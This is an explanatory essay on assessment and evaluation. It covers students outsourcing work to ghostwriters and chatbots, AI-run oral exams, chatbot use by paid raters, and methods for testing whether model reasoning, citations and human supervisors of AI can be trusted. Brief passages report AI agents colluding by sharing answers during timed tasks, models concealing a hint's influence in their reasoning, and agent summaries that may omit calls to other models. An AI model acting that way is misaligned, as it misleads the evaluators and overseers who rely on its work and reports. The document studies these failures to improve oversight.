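| Pilot (catch 62%, clear 96%) | 24% | 50% | 87% |
| Larger study, before training (58%, 83%) | 7% | 18% | 59% |
| Larger study, after training (82%, 87%) | 11% | 29% | 73% |

The 6% is an assumption, because the student survey it comes from also counted unpaid help. If we instead use the 2% who admitted to buying work, three out of four accusations would be false even at the pilot's error rates. Those rates are also uncertain, since the pilot's confidence interval for the share of honest work correctly identified runs from 89% to 99%. Across that range, if the detection rate stays at 62% and students bought 6% of the work, between about a quarter and four fifths of the accusations would be correct.

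Dawson notes that many universities decide these cases on the balance of probabilities, so cheating has to be more likely than not. By this calculation, a marker's suspicion alone doesn't reliably meet even that fairly low standard, but it is a reason to look for more evidence, such as earlier drafts, the file's history or the student's previous work.

A second marker could help. If two markers made their mistakes independently, and the university acted only when both flagged an assignment, about 94% of the accusations would be correct at the pilot's rates, but the markers would catch only 38% of the bought work. Their mistakes also wouldn't be independent, because a badly organised essay by an honest student is likely to look suspicious to both.

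### When the ghostwriter is a chatbot

Students can now have an AI model write an essay immediately instead of paying a stranger and waiting for it. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) tested how well the University of Reading could detect exam answers written by GPT-4. They created accounts for 33 fictitious psychology students and submitted 63 GPT-4 answers alongside 1,134 from real students, who took the exams at home. Some exams asked for short answers and others for a 1,500-word essay. The researchers pasted each question into a standard prompt and submitted GPT-4's output almost unchanged.

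Markers who didn't know about the experiment failed to detect 94% of the AI submissions, or about 59 of the 63. These submissions were the easiest kind to detect because the text was unedited, and a real student would probably have edited it. On average, the AI submissions scored about half a grade boundary higher than the students' work. Within a module, they had an 83.4% chance of outscoring an equal number of randomly chosen student submissions.

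This result is closer to Lines's than to the pilot's, because nobody had warned the markers to look for fake students. Warned markers might have caught more of them, but also made more false accusations. The comparison of grades is also weakened because the real students had the internet and could have used AI themselves, so some of the "human" marks may partly reflect GPT-4's work. GPT-4 is now an old model, and current ones write better essays.

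Detection software doesn't solve the problem. Scarfe and colleagues mention that OpenAI withdrew its own detector, which recognised only 26% of AI-written text, and that some detectors flag second-language writers more often than native speakers. Newer detectors are better, but students can get software that rewrites AI text to look human.

The number of students who cheat with AI tools is harder to establish than the number who buy essays, partly because students disagree about what counts as cheating. Newton (2025) surveyed UK undergraduates in August 2024 for *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?* When asked directly, 8.9% said they had used AI tools to cheat in the past year, and another 9.4% had used them but didn't know whether it was cheating.

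The survey also included an indirect question, which lets students confess without anyone knowing who has confessed. One group read six harmless statements, such as "I wear glasses or contact lenses for reading", and reported only how many were true of them. Another group read the same six plus a statement that they had used AI to cheat. If the groups are otherwise alike, the share of cheats is the difference between the average counts:

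$$\hat{p} = \bar{y}_{\text{seven}} - \bar{y}_{\text{six}}$$

This came to 21.9%, well over twice the direct figure. The anonymity makes the estimate very noisy, because most of the variation in the counts comes from things like who wears glasses. The standard error was 6.5 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 35%. A study in Vietnam found a similar difference. When asked directly, 9.6% admitted to cheating, while the indirect method gave an estimate of 23.7%.

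In Newton's 2025 survey, students decided for themselves what "cheating" meant. One student had AI turn research notes into a first draft and called that cheating. Another had ChatGPT plan the essay and divide up the time before the deadline, and said that wasn't cheating.

A much larger study appeared in *Science* in May 2026. Kapoor, writing for UC Berkeley, reports that over 95,000 undergraduates at 20 US research universities took part. About two thirds used generative AI, and at least 9% of those users had cheated with it, or about 6% of all the students. The cheating rate was 26% among daily users and 7% among monthly users. Igor Chirikov, who led the study, told Kapoor that he can't tell from the data whether frequent use leads students to cheat or students inclined to cheat use AI more.

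The researchers used an indirect method too, so embarrassment is unlikely to be the main reason their figure is lower than the British one. The main reason may be the wording of the question. Benjamin Chan and Sara Brownell point out in Times Higher Education's *Why timing matters for research into students’ GenAI misuse* (2026) that the question was about submitting AI-generated content as one's own work, knowing that this might not be allowed. A student who asked a chatbot for the answers to a multiple-choice test could truthfully say no. Only 5% of biology students said yes, but large biology courses rely heavily on questions with one right answer, so biology students may have had fewer chances to cheat in the way the question described.

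The students answered the survey in spring 2024, before models that reason at length were released, and Chirikov says it already feels "from a past life". It is still useful as a lower bound for that year, but it is probably much too low as an estimate for 2026.

### Changing the task

If markers miss most AI-written work and half of their accusations may be wrong, a university can gain more by changing the assessment than by investigating students. When students can't easily outsource a task, the mark reflects their own work and the examiner doesn't have to prove who did it. This fits the argument that cheating matters mainly because it makes scores invalid.

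Some popular changes to assignments don't work. Dawson warns that students can buy completed versions of realistic professional tasks as easily as essays, and that ghostwriters can meet very short deadlines. In 2019 Tracey Bretag, Rowena Harper and their co-authors published a survey in which 14,086 Australian students judged how likely each of 13 types of task was to lead to contract cheating. Students rated tasks with a short deadline and tasks worth a large part of the final mark as the most likely to do so, with about a third thinking cheating likely. A series of small graded tasks, which many teachers regard as safer, ranked third.

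Students thought reflections on a work placement, oral examinations, personalised tasks and work done in class were the least likely to be outsourced, though no type of task scored zero. The Conversation's *Doing away with essays won't necessarily stop students cheating* adds that teachers set these four least often, presumably because they take more time and money.

These are students' opinions about temptation, not counts of what they did. The Conversation mentions earlier data in which students reported more undetected cheating in exams than in other kinds of work, even though supervised exams look safe. The ranking also predates ChatGPT. A ghostwriter who had never met the student would struggle to write a convincing reflection on her hospital placement, but a chatbot can produce one from a few of her notes. A personalised task also offers little protection if the student can paste in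 the personal details. Of the four, oral exams and supervised work in class have probably lost the least protection against cheating.

Chirikov objects to moving all assessment into exam rooms because short, supervised tests cover only a narrow range of skills, and students need long projects to learn others. Dawson, in *Academic integrity vs (?) assessment security*, suggests that because securing every task is expensive and bad for learning, a university should secure the few that show whether a student has met the aims of the whole degree.

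A pharmacy school could apply this by keeping its take-home case reports, which teach students to research a problem properly, but giving them little weight. Supervised sessions, in which each student gets a new patient and a drug reference, would decide who qualifies. Ines could still message her cousin about the case reports, but she wouldn't learn much from it and would have to treat the new patient alone.

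The school shouldn't treat a student's lower mark in the supervised session as proof of cheating on the report. Some honest students are slow, nervous, or much better with a week to think.

### When a model gets help from another model

An AI agent can also get help with a task. It may send part of the work to another language model or to a solver, a program that answers precisely stated problems, such as finding a timetable that meets a list of conditions. This is fine if the rules permit it, but reporting the score under the main model's name alone is then misleading. The evaluator should name everything that contributed, including versions and limits on use, as in "the small model, with at most one call per question to the large model".

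Suppose that system answers 170 of 200 questions about drug interactions correctly. The log records 90 calls to the large model. When the evaluator reruns the test without the large model, the small model gets 110 right. The large model alone gets 172 right.

From the totals, the small model looks almost useless, since the large one does slightly better without it. The log gives a fairer picture. On the 110 questions for which the small model didn't ask for help, it got 100 right. On the other 90, the system got 70 right, but the small model managed only 10 of them in the rerun. It was evidently good at recognising which questions it couldn't answer. If it had asked for help on 90 questions at random, the evaluator would expect a total of only

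$$110 \times 0.55 + 90 \times 0.86 \approx 138$$

where 0.55 and 0.86 are the two models' scores alone. The other 32 correct answers come from choosing well when to ask, and the small model deserves the credit for that. A customer who wants nearly the large model's accuracy at less than half the number of calls might be very happy with it. A customer who plans to run the small model on a computer with no internet connection needs to know about the 110.

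To show who did the work, the log of an agent's calls to other models has to contain the full text of each request and reply, not just the number of calls, because an agent that forwards the entire question and copies back the answer has done much less than one that asks the other model to check a single calculation. The evaluator's own software should keep the log, because the agent's closing summary may leave calls out. An agent with web access might also reach a chatbot that isn't on the list of permitted tools, so the evaluator needs a record of all outside connections.

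As with the code tool, an agent that has learned to rely on help may do worse in the rerun than it would have before that training, so the evaluator should tell it that no help is available.

Solvers need slightly different treatment because the agent first has to turn a statement such as "Dr Khan can't work the day after a night shift" into a formal condition that the solver can process. As with any tool, whether to rerun the test without the solver depends on what the score is meant to measure. An evaluator interested in the translation can mark the conditions the agent wrote, then change one fact about Dr Khan and check that the right condition changes.

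Examinees can also get help from each other. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, from collusion.wiki, describes AI agents that shared answers during timed tasks in 2026. Evaluators who run many copies of an agent at once usually treat the runs as independent. If the copies can communicate, a hundred correct answers may be the work of one copy, and the standard error will be far too small.

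### Raters who ask a chatbot

Developers also pay people to judge AI models' answers, and researchers pay people to fill in questionnaires. Who did the work matters here too, because these judgements and responses are evidence of what people think only if a person produced them.

In 2023 Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, to summarise medical abstracts. They used the workers' keystrokes and a classifier trained to recognise AI text to estimate that 33% to 46% had used a language model. The study had only 44 workers, and summarising is the kind of job people are tempted to give to a chatbot. In a larger follow-up, the group estimated the share at around 30%, and roughly halved it by asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to copy and paste. Both estimates date from the first year of ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence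 of the rate today.

The effect on results can be serious even when most raters are honest. Suppose people have no preference between two models' answers, but a popular chatbot prefers the first model's answers 80% of the time. If a third of the raters pass on the chatbot's verdict, the first model will win

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.8 = 0.6$$

of the comparisons. The developer would report that people prefer it by 60% to 40%. Checking whether the raters agree with one another won't expose the problem, because raters who copy the same chatbot agree very well. Attention checks, such as an instruction to select answer three, won't help much either, since a chatbot can follow the instruction.

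Researchers cannot reliably tell whether a person or an AI did the rating by reading the raters' written comments. Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, found that people could tell whether a person or an AI had written a questionnaire response with 76% accuracy, and that automatic detectors were unusable. If that accuracy applied equally to both kinds of text and AI wrote a third of the responses, about four in ten of the responses a researcher threw out would have been written by people. Raters who only choose between two answers leave no text to examine.

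The remedy depends on why the developer wants human raters. If the developer needs correct labels for photographs of skin conditions, and raters make fewer mistakes with a chatbot, the developer should allow chatbots and check the labels against expert diagnoses. But a chatbot's opinion is worthless, however intelligent it is, when the developer wants to know which answer patients find reassuring. The developer could then bring a smaller group into a supervised room and compare their judgements with those of the online raters. A large difference would be a good reason to distrust the online results, although people who agree to come in may differ from the online raters in other ways.

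Better pay and higher status don't remove the temptation. In 2026 the press reported that a partner at the accounting firm KPMG had used AI in a test on AI. Whether this spoiled the result depends on what the firm wanted to know. If it wanted to know whether the partner could tell when to distrust a chatbot, a chatbot's answers were no evidence of that. But if the aim was to test whether the partner could use AI to get accounting work done, the firm should have set accounting tasks and allowed AI.

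## Questioning examinees about their work

An examiner who can't tell who wrote a report can still ask the student about it. Ines might hand in an excellent case report with her cousin's help, but she would struggle if the examiner asked why she had rejected the other drugs, and then how she would change the treatment if the patient also had a fever.

### What a finished project leaves out

A finished project shows the choices its author made but rarely the options they rejected, so a student who copied it and a student who worked it out can hand in the same pages. An examiner can ask about the rejected options and follow up on a vague answer instead of guessing what the student meant.

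In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026) describe this problem in their own course on AI products at New York University. Students often submitted good written projects, but many couldn't explain a single decision in their own work when questioned in class.

The problem predates AI chatbots. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) cites research from 2021 in which about a third of beginners whose programs had passed automatic tests struggled to explain their own code. Some may have copied it, but others had probably kept changing the program until it worked. Questions therefore test understanding better than they test authorship. A poor explanation is weak evidence that somebody else did the work, and a good one doesn't prove that the student did it, since she can study an essay she bought.

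### Four questions about one project

Suppose Ines hands in a project on missed appointments. A clinic texted reminders to 300 patients, of whom 30 (10%) missed their appointments. Another 100 patients got no reminder, and 18 of them (18%) missed theirs. Ines concludes that reminders reduce the rate by 8 percentage points and that the clinic should text everyone. An examiner could ask her to do four things:

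1. Justify a choice. "Why did you leave out patients who cancelled in advance?" A good answer is that the clinic could give those appointments to someone else.
2. Say what would change if a fact changed. "Suppose the receptionist had texted only patients under 40. Would you still recommend reminders for everyone?" She should realise that age could explain the gap, and that she would have no evidence about reminders for older patients.
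3. Predict a result. "Half the texts never arrived. If you leave out the patients who didn't get theirs, what will happen to the gap?" If the failures were random, it should roughly double to 16 points, because the undelivered texts had no effect and were diluting the average.
4. Find a flaw. "I have added a sentence to your summary: 'Reminders cut missed appointments by 8%.' Is it right?" It isn't, because a fall from 18% to 10% is a reduction of about 44%.

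Ines could easily prepare for the first question, since anyone reading the project might ask it. The others are harder to rehearse if the examiner chooses the details on the day. The examiner can also check her answer to the third by running the analysis.

The questions also need to depend on the project. At Bar-Ilan University in Israel, where Sarne and colleagues used AI to examine students on their own code, staff removed topics that a student could address from the assignment's instructions alone. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (2026) describes an oral exam in which the instructor first removes all comments from the student's code. AI-written code usually comes with fluent comments, which a student could otherwise read aloud and appear to understand the code.

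### Oral exams run by people

Oral exams have a good reputation for security, and Australian students ranked them among the tasks least likely to lead to contract cheating. *Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education* (Church, Drake and Harris, 2025) cites a 2020 study by Sotiriadou and co-authors, among others, to support the view that oral exams help examiners judge the originality of a student's work and the student's grasp of the subject.

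Oral exams take a lot of staff time, though. Sarne and colleagues cite a programming course in which 21 staff gave each of 628 students two five-minute exams. This took about 180 staff hours, of which the conversations would account for only about 105. Human examiners may also mark differently from one another. According to research that Ipeirotis and Rizakos cite, this is less of a problem when examiners share a marking scheme and settle the criteria in advance.

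Before being questioned about her code, a student might paste it into a chatbot and practise answering questions about it. *A Tool-Invariant Framework* presents this as a benefit, because a student who practises until she can answer any question about her code has learned what the course was meant to teach. This argument is convincing unless she can predict the examiner's questions, in which case she may only have memorised answers.

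### The NYU voice exams

Ipeirotis and Rizakos replaced their final exam with a spoken one in which an AI agent asked each student about their project and then about a case from the course. The exam took 22 minutes on average in autumn 2025 and 30 minutes in spring 2026. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 separately marked each transcript from 0 to 4 on five criteria. Each model then read the others' marks and reasons and could change its own, and Claude combined the results into a final grade.

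The table gives the share of marks on which all three models agreed exactly, and Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement after allowing for chance. An alpha of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would produce. Researchers often want at least 0.8.

| | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Students examined | 36 | 37 |
| Exact agreement before reading the others' marks | 29% | 49% |
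| Exact agreement afterwards | 74% | 86% |
| Alpha before | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Alpha afterwards | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Students who found it more stressful than a written exam | 83% | 63% |
| Students who agreed that it tested their understanding | 70% | 66% |

In the autumn, Gemini's first marks averaged 16.3 out of 20 and Claude's 13.0, so a student's result would have depended heavily on which model did the marking.

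Marking cost about $0.29 per student in the autumn and $0.96 in the spring, when the model that combined the marks was more expensive. A $99 monthly subscription covered the voice service. Without the subscription, a 30-minute exam would cost about $3.40, compared with $25 for two human examiners at $25 an hour. Writing the questions and the marking scheme also took four to eight hours.

The students viewed the new format less favourably than WSN, NYU's student newspaper, reported. It said 70% of students thought the format tested their comprehension better, but the survey question behind that figure didn't mention any other format. Asked separately to compare the exam with a written one, half of the autumn students said it measured their understanding worse and 20% said better. In the spring, the figures were 41% and 22%. In both surveys, more than half of the students preferred written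 exams.

Some of the stress came from faults in the first version. The agent asked several questions at once in 31% of its turns, and interrupted students with "Are you there?" after five seconds of silence. Its voice was cloned from a recording of a professor's conference speech, and one student advised, "Make it less mean." By the spring, the agent had a calmer voice and asked several questions at once in only 11% of its turns. Fewer students found the spring exam stressful, but they were different students and several things had changed at once.

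The agent was also bad at choosing cases at random. When told to pick one of eight, it chose the same case in six of its first seven exams. A student whose friends had taken the exam could have prepared for that case, so ordinary software chose the cases in the spring.

### Why agreement between graders isn't enough

Agreement between graders is a form of reliability. It means that a student would get much the same mark from another grader, but it doesn't show that the exam measures understanding. If all three models gave high marks for confident, well-organised answers, they would agree closely even if some of those answers lacked substance.

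The higher figures in the table are weak evidence even of reliability, because by then the graders had read one another's marks. Ipeirotis and Rizakos argue that the models had good reasons for changing their marks, since the models quoted the transcript to justify each change. But they can't rule out that the models were simply drawn towards one another's marks. The first-round figures are a better guide to how well independent graders agree.

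The course's instructor and teaching assistant also marked all 36 autumn exams. The instructor's marks were closest to Gemini's, which were lenient, but he accepted most of the other models' lower marks after reading their evidence. He may have been right, but his agreement was not an independent check because he had already seen the models' arguments.

A grader can be consistent and still be wrong. At Bar-Ilan, staff supplied a faulty file with an assignment. The model that reviewed the code attributed the fault to the students and took points off 148 of 216 submissions. A second copy of the model might well have made the same error.

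Ipeirotis and Rizakos propose a follow-up study in which experts who haven't seen the AI marks would re-mark a random sample of exams against criteria fixed in advance. That would show whether the AI marks match expert judgment of the transcripts, but not whether the conversation brought out what the students understood. To test that, the same students should also do new work under supervision, such as repeating their analysis with different data and explaining what changed. If the oral marks predict the quality of this work better than the original project marks do, the exam is probably measuring understanding. The researchers should also rate how fluently each student speaks, and check whether fluent students get higher oral marks than others who do equally well on the new work.

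The Bar-Ilan results provide a little evidence on this. The AI examined 247 students by text, asking each of them three questions about specific lines of their code. On the third assignment, students' oral scores had almost no correlation with the quality of their code (−0.07), but a moderate correlation with their average grades across the degree (0.42). Nearly everyone had scored at least 90% on the automatic tests in the first two assignments, so those tests were of little use for identifying who understood the work.

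The oral score therefore reflected something about the students that their code didn't. This may have been their understanding of the code, or their ability to read carefully and write clearly under time pressure, which helps with most university exams. Sarne and colleagues don't claim to have validated the marks against human examiners.

### Fluency, anxiety and live help

A spoken exam rewards people who can put an answer together quickly. One international student at NYU said the difficulty was not the material but "articulating my thoughts under pressure in English". A stutter or a slow start could cause the same difficulty. If the score is meant to measure understanding, differences due to fluency or anxiety are construct-irrelevant variance. An examiner can reduce them by giving students a practice session, time to think and the option to type their answers. Ipeirotis and Rizakos plan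 to have the agent wait 30 seconds before it speaks, because students still complained of interruptions when it waited 15.

Some NYU students who already had special arrangements for anxiety found an AI examiner less stressful than a typical exam, so anxiety isn't always a reason to avoid AI examiners.

In a remote exam, a chatbot can also listen to the questions and feed the student answers through an earpiece. NYU's students took the exam at home and recorded themselves on video, but Ipeirotis and Rizakos concede that neither the video nor the transcript would expose a student who sounded natural repeating such answers. Follow-up questions don't help, because the chatbot can answer those too.

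Cheating is even easier in typed exams, since a student can paste in the answers. Church and colleagues built a prototype that questions students about their essays, and concluded that students should use it only in a supervised room on a secure computer. Bar-Ilan used a locked-down computer in a room with two cameras and no supervisor. The instructor saw no cheating, but watched only about five minutes of each hour of video.

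### Interviewing a model

In *LLM-as-an-Interviewer* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024), one model interviewed another. The interviewer, GPT-4o, first altered a question from an existing benchmark so that the other model was less likely to have memorised it. If the answer was wrong, it gave feedback without revealing the solution and let the model try again. Then it asked follow-up questions. One of these changed a riddle so that each of David's sisters had two brothers, and asked how many brothers David had. (He has one, because he is one of the two.)

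GPT-4o scored 55% on a set of maths problems in an ordinary test. When it was interviewed on altered versions of the problems, it got 44% right at the first attempt and 64% by the third. Memorised answers may partly explain the initial drop, but the interviewer also marked the working, so the two tests weren't equally strict. The later rise reflects both the model's ability and the interviewer's help, since even learning that an answer is wrong is useful. GPT-4o was also only about 90% accurate as an interviewer.

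These models are now old, but interviews are still useful. OpenAI used interviews in its audit of SWE-bench Verified to find out what models had memorised. Newer work on explanations relies more on experiments. In *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), an AI investigator looks for odd behaviour in a model, then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and reruns the model to find the cause.

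One of the models it investigated, Gemma 3 27B, had to explain a short function called `randomNum(max, min)`. Despite the names, the function adds `min` to a random whole number from 0 to `max` − 1, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and got it wrong in 26 of 30 runs. When the investigator renamed the inputs `a` and `b`, Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 runs. It evidently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic. An interviewer who asked Gemma why it had made the mistake would have got an answer, but wouldn't have known whether to believe it.

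### Judging the steps as well as the answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Nwadike and colleagues argue that evaluators should mark this reasoning as well as the answer, checking whether it is valid and faithful. Reasoning is valid if each step is correct and the steps fit together, and faithful if it reflects what the model actually relied on.

A model might remember an answer and then write a flawless derivation of it. The derivation would be valid but not faithful, because it played no part in the model's answer. Whether that matters depends on what the score is for. It doesn't affect whether a proof is correct, but it makes the derivation a poor guide for an examiner who wants to predict what the model will do with the next problem.

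Evaluators usually test faithfulness by asking a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B when given the hint, the hint probably influenced it, and the evaluators check whether the model acknowledges this in its reasoning.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites 2025 results in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young then tested 12 open-weight models (which anyone can download) on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

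These rates don't establish steady progress, because they come from different models and depend on who decides what counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

It also matters whether the examiner reads a model's reasoning or only its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced a model. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint in its preliminary reasoning but not in the answer it gave the user. In only 0.5% did it mention the hint in the answer but not in the reasoning. These figures come from a keyword search, so some of the mentions may not be admissions that the model followed the hint. For example, a model might write "the professor says B, but I should check."

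Nwadike and colleagues accept that stated reasoning is often unfaithful, but they favor measuring and improving its faithfulness rather than ignoring the reasoning. They also cite work arguing that hint tests are too strict, because a hint can shape the reasoning without the model mentioning it. They suggest changing a step in the reasoning that should affect the answer and checking whether the answer changes.

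For example, an examiner could take a model's working for the dorvane question, change "80%" to "60%" in "the enzyme removes 80% of the drug", and let the model continue. If it still concludes that the patient can take at most 12 mg, it probably wasn't using that step. But it might instead have noticed that the figure disagreed with the fact sheet and corrected it, which would be good reasoning. The examiner can avoid this ambiguity by changing the fact sheet as well and starting again.

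### Citations added to a finished answer

Citations raise the same problem. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) distinguishes a correct citation, whose source supports the claim, from a faithful one, whose source the model actually used. If a model learned in training that nitrofurantoin is suitable at 22 weeks of pregnancy, then finds a page that agrees and cites it, the citation is correct but not faithful. A reader would wrongly assume the model learned the fact from that page.

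In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) gave a small model five passages and asked who played the Joker in a Batman film. It named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then copied four words of its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a passage about a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon passage, although the article about Ledger was still there.

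This happened with 9% to 15% of the claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and with 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three search agents trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no better overall. The tests were large enough that an improvement of seven points would probably have shown up.

The experiment is good evidence that the model sometimes chose its citations by matching words, but weaker evidence that the original citations were unfaithful. The altered passage now contained some support for the answer, and even when a citation didn't change, the model may never have used the passage it cited. All four models had only about seven billion parameters, so the rates may differ for larger ones.

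Another version of the experiment shows how easily such a test can mislead. Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in passages that the model had already cited for a different sentence. Because of how they had chosen the passages, the model cited them in 100% of cases without the planted words. With the planted words, it cited them in 79% to 90% of cases, which would look terrible without that baseline.

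To check whether a model used a source, an examiner can change a fact in the source and ask the question again. This works best with invented facts like those about dorvane. Agents often make poor use of the evidence they find, so a list of good sources at the end of an answer shouldn't earn marks by itself.

### Why predictions are stronger evidence

Examinees can easily make an explanation fit an answer they have already given. Speaking well helps them less when they have to predict what would happen in a changed case, because the examiner can check the prediction against what happens.

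Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used predictions to test explanations. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. A second model then has to predict what the first will decide about a similar patient, perhaps one who is older. It makes this prediction once without the explanation and once with it. If its accuracy is $A_0$ without the explanation and $A_1$ with it, the value of the explanation is

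$$\frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

An explanation that raised accuracy from 80% to 85% would score 0.25, because it removed a quarter of the errors.

The scores for 18 models ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, so the explanations contained some information about how the models decided. But about 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it made the car swerve into the men. Its original explanation sounded reasonable but contained no hint that it would do this.

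Models may have information about themselves that outsiders lack. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations were more useful than those from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect behaviour. Each model learned to predict the other's behaviour as accurately as its own. The two studies used different tasks and models, so both results could be right.

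In the same study, training a model to make these predictions worked better than training it to explain itself. Models trained to predict got much better at telling whether an edit would change their answer, and did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 when it read the same conversation. Models trained to explain themselves gave explanations that helped weak models predict behaviour but misled strong ones, because the explanations often included confident, specific claims that were wrong.

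All four questions in the script are useful for examining people. Asking the student to justify a choice is a good way to begin, because it relaxes a student who did the work and may quickly expose one who never read it. But most of the marks should depend on the questions about the changed fact, the prediction and the flaw. The examiner should ask for several predictions, since the answer to a single yes-or-no question is easy to guess. Some of the changed facts should make no difference, or students will learn to say that every change matters.

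Asking a model to justify a choice is the weakest of the four requests, because a fluent model can give a good reason for almost any answer. Mancoridis and colleagues similarly found that models that could define a concept often couldn't apply it. Asking a model to find a flaw works only if some of the material is correct, because many models report faults in correct work.

A model's prediction about its own behaviour is less useful than a person's, because the examiner can test the model on the changed case as often as necessary. The model's explanations still help the examiner decide which changes to try. If GPT-5.2 appeals to a principle of not taking active measures, the examiner can swap the men and the women in the case and see whether the model still follows that principle.

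## Testing the people who supervise AI systems

An examiner can rerun a model on a changed case many times, but a supervisor usually sees each output once and has to decide whether to approve it. The pharmacist who approved 100 antibiotic recommendations without looking at them was right 95 times, so her total score did not measure how well she checks.

A good supervisor finds the AI's errors and accepts its correct work. A pharmacist who rejects every AI recommendation lets none of its errors through, but her hospital gains nothing from using it. A supervisor should also recognize when she can't tell whether the AI is right, so that she can pass the case to somebody who can.

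### A test with 20 known errors

Suppose a hospital takes 100 recommendations from its AI system, and two specialists agree that 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The hospital shuffles them and asks five pharmacists to approve or flag each one. The 20 wrong ones are seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among real work to see whether a checker finds them.

| Pharmacist | Errors caught (of 20) | Correct outputs flagged (of 80) | Right decisions (of 100) |
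|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Flags everything | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| Flags 30% at random | 6 | 24 | 62 |
| Leila | 14 | 8 | 86 |
| Tom | 10 | 8 | 82 |

Approving everything scores 80% and takes no skill. Tom found half of the errors and beats that score by only two points.

The sensitivity index, written $d'$ and pronounced "d-prime", is a better measure. Psychologists borrowed it from radar engineering in the 1950s. If a supervisor flags a fraction $H$ of the wrong outputs and a fraction $F$ of the correct ones, then

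$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ turns a fraction into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Leila flagged 70% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the correct ones, so her index is $0.52 - (-1.28) \approx 1.8$. Tom's is $0 - (-1.28) \approx 1.3$. Someone who flags at random has the same $H$ and $F$, and an index of zero.

The formula assumes that every output makes the supervisor suspicious to some degree, and that she flags an output when her suspicion passes a threshold. The index estimates how much more suspicious she is of wrong outputs than of correct ones, wherever she sets the threshold. If Leila became more cautious, she might catch 18 errors and flag 24 correct outputs. Her index would still be 1.8, but she would make only 74 right decisions, fewer than the pharmacist who approves everything. The hospital might still prefer her to be more cautious. She would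 catch four more errors and raise 16 more false alarms, which is worth it if a missed error does more than four times as much harm as a false alarm.

The formula is undefined when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, as it is for the pharmacist who approves everything. A common fix is to add 0.5 to each count of flags and 1 to each total. This would give her an index of about 0.5 only because the test has more correct outputs than wrong ones, so it is safer to publish the raw counts as well.

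Twenty errors are also too few to measure a catch rate well. The standard error of Leila's 70% is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{20}} \approx 0.10$$

so her true rate could easily be 20 points higher or lower. Tom's 50% is at the edge of that range, and the difference between them is only about 1.3 standard errors. The hospital can't conclude that Leila is the better checker. Halving the margin would take 80 errors. Her index is uncertain too, by about 0.7 either way.

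The hospital can test whether Leila knows when she can't tell by letting her mark cases for referral but still asking for her best guess on each. She made 14 mistakes (six missed errors and eight false alarms). If she refers 15 cases and nine of the mistakes are among them, she is right on 80 of the 85 she kept. Referring 15 cases at random would have removed only about two mistakes. Caplin, Li and colleagues found that workers with accurate beliefs about their own ability made better use of AI help, so this part of the test should have its own score.

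### When errors are rare

A fifth of the outputs in this test were wrong. If the hospital's AI is good, its error rate in actual use may be one in 100, and people miss more errors when errors are rare. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had volunteers search for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in 100 did.

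Later experiments suggested that people mostly raise their threshold for reporting a target, rather than get worse at seeing it. In other experiments, many of the misses disappeared when people could correct their last answer, so some were probably slips by people used to pressing "no". A pharmacist clicking "approve" for the 300th time that day could make the same slip.

Raising the threshold is understandable. If Leila checks 1,000 outputs, ten of which contain errors, and performs as she did in the test, she will flag seven of the errors and 99 correct outputs, and her colleagues will soon complain. But if she responds by flagging only 1% of correct outputs, her catch rate will fall from 70% to about 30%, although her index will still be 1.8. The hospital's test will then have overestimated how many errors she catches in practice.

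Airports have a partial solution called threat image projection. Software occasionally adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. Whether or not the screener responds, the screener then sees a message that the threat was fake. This keeps screeners from seeing threats too rarely and measures each screener's catch rate during ordinary shifts.

A hospital could likewise seed its AI's outputs with wrong recommendations, provided its software stops them before they reach a patient. The best seeds are errors that the AI made and someone else caught, because invented ones may be too obvious. The test is slow. With one seed per 100 outputs, a pharmacist has to check 2,000 outputs to see 20 seeds.

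Seeding also gives an estimate of how many real errors get through. If Leila caught 14 of 20 seeded errors and 21 real ones over the same period, there were probably about $21/0.7 = 30$ real errors, of which she missed about nine. Given the uncertainty in her catch rate, the total could be anything from 23 to 42. If real errors are harder to spot than seeded ones, the total is higher still.

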